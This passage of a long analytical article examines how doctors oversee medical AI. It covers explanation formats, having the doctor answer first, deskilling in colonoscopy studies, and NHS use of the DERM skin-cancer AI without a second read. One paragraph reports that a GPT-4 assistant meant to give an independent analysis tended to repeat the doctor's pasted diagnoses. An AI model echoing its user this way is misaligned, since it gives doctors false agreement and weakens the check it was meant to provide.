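Results for heatmaps elsewhere are mixed. They helped the Milan radiologists resist wrong advice, but made no significant difference to those in the 2023 mammography pilot. Some radiologists in the pilot also had a chart of the features said to explain each suggestion, such as the shape and density of a mass. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI and 88.5% with an AI and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not significant. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

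Chatbots can give their reasons in words, which might be easier to check than coloured patches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the gains from the other two were small enough to be due to chance.

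Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give little support to that part of the conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning probably helped mostly by persuading them to accept correct advice. It also came with slightly better advice, correct in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis. The ranked list of five diagnoses did worst. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time, despite having four others to consider. In each format, only a few of the 20 cases had wrong advice, and they were not always the same cases, so these rates could be well off.

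### Having the doctor answer first

Answering first did not protect the Milan radiologists from the AI's mistakes. In other experiments, doctors who committed to an opinion hardly changed it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, and the others saw them only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They also found the AI less useful. They didn't take longer, which removes one practical objection to having doctors answer first.

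The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were just as reluctant to change their answers. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 (10%). Across these 1,953 disagreements, the advice corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of only 57 correct answers.

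AI can also influence a doctor without changing her answer. Some of the Romanian residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's result. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which suggests that they felt reassured and did not re-examine the image.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The trial used written cases, 70 American doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued both analyses. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The three-point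 difference in final scores could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

This result favours showing doctors the AI's opinion early when the AI is good, as it was here. It is little evidence about protection from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's output. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's analysis lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8%) and raised it in 52.

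Letting the doctor go first also had an unexpected flaw in the trial. Doctors pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, then tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Such agreement is of little use as a second opinion. The simple remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's. Image software that never receives the doctor's opinion doesn't have this problem.

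The difficulty with checked clearance is that a reviewer whose list contains only moles the AI has cleared knows its opinion before she opens the first picture. A clinic could hide the AI's opinion by mixing flagged and cleared moles. Where dermatologists already assess the flagged ones from photographs, this would add no pictures to the total, and about one in 17 pictures would show a cancer instead of one in 220. The reviewer's stubbornness would then be useful, because catching a missed cancer means standing by a suspicion that the AI doesn't share. But she could no longer deal with the flagged moles first or go through the cleared ones quickly, so the clinic would lose much of what it bought the AI for.

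### From written cases to clinics

The two Lahore trials of wrong advice used only written cases, so they don't show whether the 20-hour course or the traffic light would help doctors reading images. The difference matters because a written case usually gives the doctor the facts that contradict bad advice, but when the AI misses a cancer in an image, the doctor has to find it herself. Researchers have tested explanations mainly with images, and the order of opinions with both images and written cases.

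None of these experiments took place in routine care. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of what influences doctors' use of AI, including but not limited to these remedies, and found only two set in real clinics. One obstacle is that the mistakes are rare. At three missed cancers per 1,000 referrals, a skin clinic would need about 33,000 referrals to test a remedy on 100 missed cancers. It would be quicker to slip pictures of known cancers into the ordinary workload, a few at a time, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with mammograms.

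## The Polish colonoscopy study and the loss of diagnostic skill

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistake only if she could have made the diagnosis herself. Doctors who use AI every day may gradually lose that ability. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them.

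The AI analyses the live video and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some products also play a sound. The endoscopist (the doctor doing the examination) decides whether each marked spot is a polyp. She also has to notice any polyp the software leaves unmarked, and to steer the camera behind the bowel's folds, because the software can't mark what the camera doesn't show.

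Nobody knows how many adenomas an endoscopist has missed, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer bowel cancers later. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). But the rate also depends on the patients. For example, adenomas are much more common in older people.

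### Four centres in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a randomised trial. After that, the AI was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

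The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference. The more dangerous findings did not become rarer. The endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that any extra missed growths were mostly minor.

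Scimex quotes a comment published with the study that called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and his co-authors were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study. They described it as "hypothesis-generating" and said that better trials are needed to show whether the effect is real.

### What else changed that winter

The researchers didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the four centres used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Total workload may have risen less, because the screening examinations had stopped. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more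 of them were men. For more than a third of all patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues answer that more male patients should have raised the detection rate, and that the fall remained after their adjustments. They also argue that such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in three months for unrelated reasons. These are reasonable replies, but adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for polyps, so they can't tell whether endoscopists at the busier centres hurried.

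The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give some reason to suspect that the mix of patients had changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the centres had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Yet across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the rate by about eight points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. Or the endoscopists may have become less careful, even when using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because using it on some days made doctors worse on days without it.

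Chance probably accounts for part of the fall too, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, lost 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

If the effect is real, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. The patient's adenoma is missed either way, but a lapse of attention may be easier to reverse.

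### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 examined what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

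| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it came. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, since when the researchers measured the Polish endoscopists' unaided work, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. It may also matter that AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection rate. If they took little notice of the AI's boxes, removing the boxes would have had little effect on their performance.

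The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian figures for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall of about five points, and the Polish figures with a fall of less than two.

In Yokohama, endoscopists worked both with and without AI over the same period, as in Poland, but for three years. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms and compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with it to 2,356 similar ones done without. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also points out that the research team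 included developers of the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Yokohama data, points out that endoscopists found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial polyps. Differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation, because they were not randomised and an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook. The letter also argues, more convincingly, that if AI mainly adds tiny adenomas to the count, the detection rate becomes a poorer guide to how well a colonoscopy protects the patient. That would weaken the evidence from the reassuring studies as well as the alarming one.

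The Polish finding has been neither confirmed nor refuted. In his October 2026 review, Sánchez classes it as a "signal", his label for results from single studies or from designs open to other explanations. Even a signal is more than researchers had before. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reviewed 22 papers and found interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, but no measurements of doctors' skill before and after AI.

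### Doctors who never learn to do without it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a doctor once had. A trainee who has always worked with AI might never acquire the skill, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". This is harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter responding to the Polish study, worry that trainees will wait for the software's marks instead of learning to search the bowel systematically. They also worry about serrated lesions, a kind of precancerous growth that the study's detection rate left out.

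*Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (Ho, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Hong Kong in which 22 trainees had a detection rate of 57.5% with AI and 44.5% without. Trainees could get this result either by learning from the AI or by merely relying on it.

The study by Orzeszko and colleagues in Kraków is more informative because it tested doctors after the AI was taken away. Three endoscopists had trained with AI and three without, and the researchers examined each one's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained endoscopists had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov feared. Orzeszko and colleagues think that checking the AI's frequent false alarms may have taught the trainees to look more carefully.

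This is encouraging, but six doctors is a small sample, even with 6,000 colonoscopies. One or two gifted trainees, or a better teacher, could explain the whole difference. The trainees were not randomly assigned, and the researchers had no record of the trainees' detection rates during training.

The results were less encouraging for the inexperienced Norwegians. Their final, unaided colonoscopies came on average 17 months after their first ones, but they were hardly any better at finding polyps once the researchers had adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination. The AI may have held them back, or they may have already reached a plateau. It is impossible to know which without a group that trained for the same period with no AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

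In *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American gastroenterology trainees, nearly 82% said that every programme should offer hands-on experience with AI, but most thought this should wait until at least the second year.

### Better software, less practice

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for people who perform ultrasound scans, says that safe use of AI depends on someone who can recognise when it is wrong, but that people who learn only with AI may never gain that ability. The guidelines note that nobody has yet shown this directly in ultrasound.

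The problem grows as the software improves. In the earlier skin cancer example, a clinician checking cleared moles would see a cancer every five or six working days. If the AI's sensitivity rose from 95% to 99%, she would see one about every 27 working days. She would have less practice at recognising missed cancers and more reason to expect none.

Patients would still be better off with the stronger AI when it is working normally. About 1.9 cancers per 1,000 referrals would get past the weaker AI and a reviewer who catches 38% of the cancers it misses, compared with 0.6 for the stronger AI and a reviewer who catches none. The lost skill matters most when something goes wrong, for example when the software is unavailable or a new camera produces images it handles badly. Vara's plan to return a clinic to full radiologist reading when its results deteriorate depends on radiologists still being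 able to read well without the AI.

Some doctors expect the problem to go away on its own. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when there were complications. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison is fair for skills that technology makes unnecessary, but it fits a reviewer less well because her job is to deal with the cases the technology gets wrong.

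In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists who spend less effort watching for polyps may put more into getting the whole bowel in view or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish study can't show whether this shift happened, because it didn't measure those other tasks.

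### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest doing this in routine care or in simulation, and auditing doctors' results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Hospitals may have to schedule these sessions. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at American veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

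None of these studies compared doctors who regularly practised without AI with doctors who never did. The Polish centres came closest, by accident. After AI arrived, 47% of their colonoscopies were still done without it, far more than a hospital would probably set aside for practice, yet unaided detection fell. In Yokohama, detection held steady or rose with a similar mixture. Time without AI may therefore not be enough by itself to maintain skill. The AI-free days in Poland were part of a trial and weren't designed as training, so sessions in which endoscopists learn what they missed might work better.

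If AI really raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, endoscopists who practise by switching it off one day in five would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients per 1,000. Radiologists and dermatologists can avoid this risk to patients by practising on stored images with known diagnoses. Recorded videos would let endoscopists practise only part of their skill, because someone else has already steered the camera.

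Separate audits would be useful mainly for whole departments. An auditor would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 800 from after to reliably detect a fall from 28% to 22%. The 19 Polish endoscopists together did fewer than that. A hospital could learn from such an audit that its doctors were getting worse, but rarely which of them most needed the practice.

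## Skin cancer triage in the English NHS, with and without a second read

Hospitals in England are beginning to drop the second read for most patients whose moles are cleared by DERM, a skin cancer AI. In October 2026, the 18 NHS trusts in the South East, which cover 9 million people, began introducing DERM in a form that lets them discharge patients before a dermatologist has seen the pictures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 English trusts were already using the software. In February 2024, Skin Analytics' *9 additional NHS trusts to use AI to reduce skin cancer backlog* counted 12 trusts and primary care providers. The NHS has used DERM both with and without a second read, so its record gives some idea of what the second read achieves.

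### From referral to result

A patient whose family doctor makes an urgent referral for a changing mole goes first to a photography clinic. Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe how this worked at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A photographer or healthcare assistant recorded the patient's consent and medical history, then photographed the mole with an iPhone, including one picture through a dermoscope. (In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version for ordinary smartphones.)

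The same member of staff decided whether DERM could assess the mole. DERM can't assess moles under nails, on palms or soles, hidden by hair or tattoos, or wider than 15 mm. Patients with such moles went straight to a hospital dermatologist. According to NICE, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway in the company's NHS data were unsuitable for DERM.

DERM analyses only the picture taken through the dermoscope and returns one of seven labels: the three main skin cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), three precancerous or atypical conditions, and benign. It gives the most serious label that the picture could justify, even when a harmless one is more likely. This helps it catch cancers, but also gives many healthy people a frightening label.

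If DERM labelled any of the patient's moles as something other than benign, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the pictures remotely and chose between discharge, follow-up and a biopsy. If all the labels were benign, a consultant dermatologist working for Skin Analytics gave the case a second read within 48 hours. The consultant had the medical history and the ordinary photographs, neither of which DERM uses, and either agreed with DERM and let the discharge go ahead or disagreed and passed the case to the hospital. There is no second read when DERM is used autonomously.

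The discharge applies only to the urgent pathway. DERM recognises six kinds of benign lesion, and clinical experts told NICE that people with other skin conditions might lose the diagnosis and treatment advice they would have had at a first appointment. Some would join the ordinary waiting list instead, which would reduce the time DERM saves.

### What the second readers overturned

Thomas and colleagues followed two versions of DERM, the first from July 2021 to April 2022 and the second until October 2022.

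| | Cases DERM cleared | Cases the second reader overturned | Cancers among the overturned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| Version A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Version B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| Version B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |

The second readers were clearly not approving the AI's decisions automatically. They behaved more like the distrustful radiologists in Strasbourg, although the mammography experiments in Cologne and Nottingham suggested they would agree with the AI too often. Their incentives may explain this, since overruling the AI on a harmless mole only sends the case to a colleague, whereas missing a melanoma is a serious mistake.

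Most of the overturns did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. In Birmingham, hospital dermatologists discharged 39% of the cases that second readers had overturned under version B. But some of the other overturns were probably useful. Version B had labeled benign 97 of the 770 Birmingham lesions that the researchers thought needed a referral. None of the 97 was a cancer, but they were precancerous or atypical.

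Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely remove the second read for low-risk lesions. All six were employees or clinical advisers of Skin Analytics, which paid for the study and helped design it, analyse it and decide to publish it.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance*, doubted that version B had performed as well as it appeared to. A change of software shouldn't alter how many patients have cancer, but after version B was introduced, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. They suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers analysed the data. At the earlier rates, about 460 more cancers would have been recorded. If even a few of these were among the 734 cases that second readers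 overturned under version B, the two zeros in the table would be wrong.

The patients in the second period were also somewhat younger. In Birmingham, 29% of the lesions came from people aged 70 or over, down from 34%. That could explain part of the fall in recorded cancers, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Anderson and his co-authors also objected to the handling of atypical moles, which look irregular and are hard to tell from melanoma. Thomas and colleagues left these out when they calculated that version B cleared 73.4% of benign lesions in Birmingham. The software classed only 78 of 193 atypical moles (40.4%) as non-malignant. Including them would lower the figure only to about 70%, and a false alarm over an atypical mole leads to an unnecessary appointment rather than a missed melanoma. The unfinished biopsies are therefore the more serious problem. The commentary concluded that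 the evidence did not support using the AI alone.

### The dermatologists' objections

The second read was meant to be temporary, and the disagreement was over when to remove it. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the external assessment for NICE, reproduces a diagram of the pathway with a note that the second read is "to be removed once evidence safe to do so".

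The British Association of Dermatologists (2021) welcomed "appropriately regulated and governed" uses of AI. It was much more critical in a letter of December 2022, which Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) quotes at length. The association argued that studies had overestimated AI's accuracy and that a system unable to recognise more than 2,000 skin diseases could miss rare cancers. It also insisted that a consultant must still confirm every benign label. It thought hospitals would do better to invest in teledermatology, in which a specialist elsewhere assesses images of the skin, because this would send patients to the right place the first time.

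Skin Analytics replied that no rule required a consultant to check DERM's output. It had introduced the second read to reassure hospitals and intended to remove it over the coming year. The company also argued that delay had its own dangers, since more than 10% of patients with urgent skin referrals were waiting over four weeks. Three months later, its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) put the number at 17,454 patients in one quarter.

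The company has the better argument about the 2,000 diseases, because DERM doesn't need to name a rash to tell that a mole is harmless. But the worry about rare cancers had some basis. Version A labeled three of 16 rare skin cancers benign. However, two of those three were melanoma deposits under the skin that hadn't changed the skin's surface, and a panel later judged them unsuitable for the service.

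The British Association of Dermatologists sounded more welcoming in a later statement. Its president, Tamara Griffiths, spoke of "the need to harness innovation", but the statement still warned against adding to existing pressures or inequalities.

### The evidence before NICE

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same patients. The dermatologists saw patients face to face in DERM-003 and assessed images remotely in DERM-005.

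| | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

These results are the best argument for autonomous use, because dermatologists also miss a few percent of cancers. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but both studies were small and neither tested for equivalence. The DERM-005 percentages are consistent with DERM missing four of 67 cancers and the dermatologists missing two, which is far too few to rank them.

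The company's dataset from NHS services was much larger, with 85,955 lesions from 72,390 people. It gave a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. But only 27,747 of those lesions had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome usable for calculating sensitivity. Thomas and colleagues reported sensitivities of 96% to 100%.

Walton and colleagues rated every DERM accuracy study they assessed as at high risk of bias, because the studies excluded many lesions that doctors see in ordinary clinics. The studies also used older versions of the software than the NHS was using by then. Nobody knew how accurate the whole pathway was, with or without DERM, because patients had no further tests after a dermatologist discharged them.

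Walton and colleagues also found strong resistance to using DERM without a dermatologist. In a Leicestershire survey, 17% of the consultants who responded agreed that benign cases needed no review by a dermatologist, and 17% were confident that the AI could reliably tell benign lesions from malignant ones. These percentages could have come from as few as six respondents, so they are weak evidence of what dermatologists in general think. Patients in DERM-005 were cautious about an AI replacing a dermatologist, but most preferred a computer's assessment to waiting weeks for an appointment.

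### From "more research" to "local confidence"

NICE's committee at first recommended more research. Its draft guidance drew formal objections that NICE had not followed its own procedures, and a resolution panel agreed. NICE has a separate framework for promising technologies with incomplete evidence, under which it weighs likely benefits against risks that hospitals can reduce while they collect more data. The panel decided that the committee had not applied this framework and that DERM would have passed if it had. The recommendation changed because NICE weighed the evidence differently, not because new evidence had shown that DERM was safe.

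In May 2025, NICE's *Recommendations* allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while its maker gathers evidence. NICE asked for regular monitoring and for a professional to review patients with black or brown skin. For everyone else, it listed review among the precautions to use "when necessary".

NHS England advised hospitals to consider starting with a second read and said they could move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that updated guidance from December 2025 recommends that move, but the sentence it quotes says only that a site "can" make it.

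The company's guide presents local confidence as a check on whether a hospital's staff take good pictures and exclude the right moles, and it can work as one. This matters because DERM's accuracy in DERM-003 varied with the model of phone, and an audit during the study by Thomas and colleagues found that staff had taken some pictures with an unapproved dermoscope. But a single hospital can't learn much about how often DERM misses cancer. As in the earlier example, a hospital that assessed 1,000 patients would expect only about three missed cancers, and its second readers might catch two. They would be quite likely to find none even if DERM were somewhat worse than that. Thomas and colleagues had suggested keeping the second read until DERM had met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites.

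Hospitals are committing themselves for longer than NICE's three-year decision, which lasts until NICE reviews the evidence in 2028. Bradford's hospitals began using DERM on 30 April 2026 for an initial three years, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). The rollout in the South East runs until 2029. In its health plan, the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval.

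Early reports from hospitals that have dropped the second read are mostly about speed. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* describes a 75% cut in clinicians' processing time. Skin Analytics expects the South East to save 13,500 consultant hours a year.

The company's own monitoring suggests that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and that 99.5% of the people it clears are free of them. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) compared DERM with dermatologists in earlier studies. When dermatologists ruled out melanoma face to face, they were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease. That is encouraging, but Edge Health noted a lack of independently assessed data from real clinics. The comparison depends on knowing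 how many of the people DERM cleared later turned out to have melanoma.

### Patients with black or brown skin

The evidence on DERM comes almost entirely from white patients. DERM-003 included no black patients, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 were black. Less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so even large studies contain few such cases. The company told NICE that DERM had missed no cancers in people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of six, but the amount of data was small. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 94 lesions in people with these skin types had a final diagnosis, and one was an invasive cancer. DERM flagged it, but a single case gives almost no information about DERM's sensitivity.

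DERM also seems to have raised more false alarms in patients with dark skin, although the numbers are small. Of the 94 lesions, 88 were benign, and DERM cleared only 39 of those (44%). Version B, which had assessed about two-thirds of the 94, cleared 70% to 73% of benign lesions overall. False alarms are less dangerous than missed cancers, but they mean more worry and appointments.

NHS England's second read for these patients is due to continue for all three years. Skin Analytics' platform can automatically send patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects about 2% to 4% of patients. This works only if someone has recorded the patient's skin type, and in Birmingham staff had not recorded it for 63% of lesions in the first period and 35% in the second. Clinical experts advised NICE that future studies should measure skin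 colour with an instrument instead of relying on the Fitzpatrick scale.

The reviewer may also be less helpful to these patients than to others. The company told NICE that health professionals assess skin lesions less accurately in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. DERM does not cover the palms, the soles or the skin under nails, where people with dark skin are most likely to get melanoma, so a dermatologist has to find those melanomas in any case.

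### Eighteen more cancers in 10,000 referrals

The earlier example of 1,000 referrals assumed that DERM had a specificity of 70%, which now looks too high. NICE presents the 70.1% to 73.4% from Thomas and colleagues as a specificity for cancer, but those figures cover only benign lesions, not precancerous or atypical ones. Version B labeled 59% of all lesions without cancer benign in Birmingham and 53% in West Suffolk. It cleared a smaller share of the patients it assessed, 41% and 25% respectively, partly because a patient with several moles needs a benign label for each. The company's own economic model assumed a specificity of 42%.

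Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 eligible patients, 6% of whom have skin cancer, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%. A second read then raises the sensitivity to 98%, the figure from NICE's external assessors. According to NICE, the company charges £17 a case for the second read. The reviewer overturns DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it has cleared.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
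|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged without a hospital dermatologist's review | about 3,980 | about 2,000 to 2,400 |
| Cancers among them | 30 | 12 |
| Patients sent to hospital dermatologists | about 6,020 | about 7,600 to 8,000 |
| Cost of the second read | none | about £68,000 |

The second read finds 18 more cancers, at about £3,800 each. It also sends roughly 1,600 to 2,000 more people to hospital dermatologists, about one in 100 of whom has a cancer that DERM missed.

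The 6% is a national average for urgent referrals, the 42% comes from the company's model, and the overturn rates come from Birmingham and West Suffolk. The 98% is based on Leicestershire data that were withheld from the published assessment as confidential. Walton and colleagues warn against estimating the accuracy of a whole pathway from separate sources like these, because a reviewer's mistakes may not be independent of the AI's. A mole that DERM classifies as harmless may look harmless to a dermatologist too. If second readers caught only 38% of the missed cancers, as the Strasbourg readers did, they would find 11 instead of 18.

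Other assumptions could change the result a lot in either direction. DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers in over 250,000 patients, which suggests that closer to 10% of the people it assesses have cancer. In that case, it would miss 50 cancers per 10,000 patients, and the second read would find 30 of them. But if DERM's sensitivity is 98%, as the company's monitoring suggests, and 6% of patients have cancer, it would miss only 12. A reviewer who caught the same proportion would find seven, at a cost of more than £9,000 each.

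In data from Birmingham and London that Walton and colleagues analysed, just under 1% of lesions were cancers that DERM would have wrongly discharged. Most were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread but can destroy the tissue around them if left untreated for long enough. About a quarter were melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas, which are more dangerous. At that proportion, four or five of the 18 extra cancers would be one of these two kinds. Finding a melanoma early can save the patient's life, since almost everyone with a stage 1 melanoma survives at least five years, compared with about 30% at stage 4.

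The main reason to drop the second read is probably to save dermatologists' time, which is scarce, rather than money. At the company's prices, DERM's assessment costs £30, and a dermatologist's look at a cleared case costs less. Skin Analytics estimates that for every 10,000 referrals, autonomous use saves a hospital about £60,000 and the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. If those appointments went to other people with urgent referrals, about 54 of them would have cancer and would learn of it sooner. However, without the second read, 18 people with cancer would go home believing they were healthy. A shorter wait probably helps each patient less than finding a cancer that would have been missed, but it would help three times as many people with cancer.

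The comparison also depends on what DERM replaces. Estimates of teledermatology's specificity range from 35% to 84.3%. A hospital whose dermatologists already clear most harmless moles from photographs would save much less by adding DERM than one that still sees every patient in person.

### Missed cancers after the second read has gone

Dropping the second read also removes the main way of measuring how many cancers DERM misses. When a second reader overturns a benign label and a biopsy then shows cancer, Skin Analytics can count the case as one of DERM's mistakes. The company wrote in 2022 that these overturned cases "are the source of our sensitivity calculations".

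In the example, DERM finds 570 cancers and misses 30. If a second read catches 18 of the 30, the measured sensitivity is 570 out of 588, or 97%. This is too high because nobody knows about the other 12. Without a second read or any other way of tracing patients, the measured sensitivity would be 570 out of 570, or 100%. The software would seem to have improved only because nobody was checking it. The measured sensitivity of a deployed system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cleared cases had a second read.

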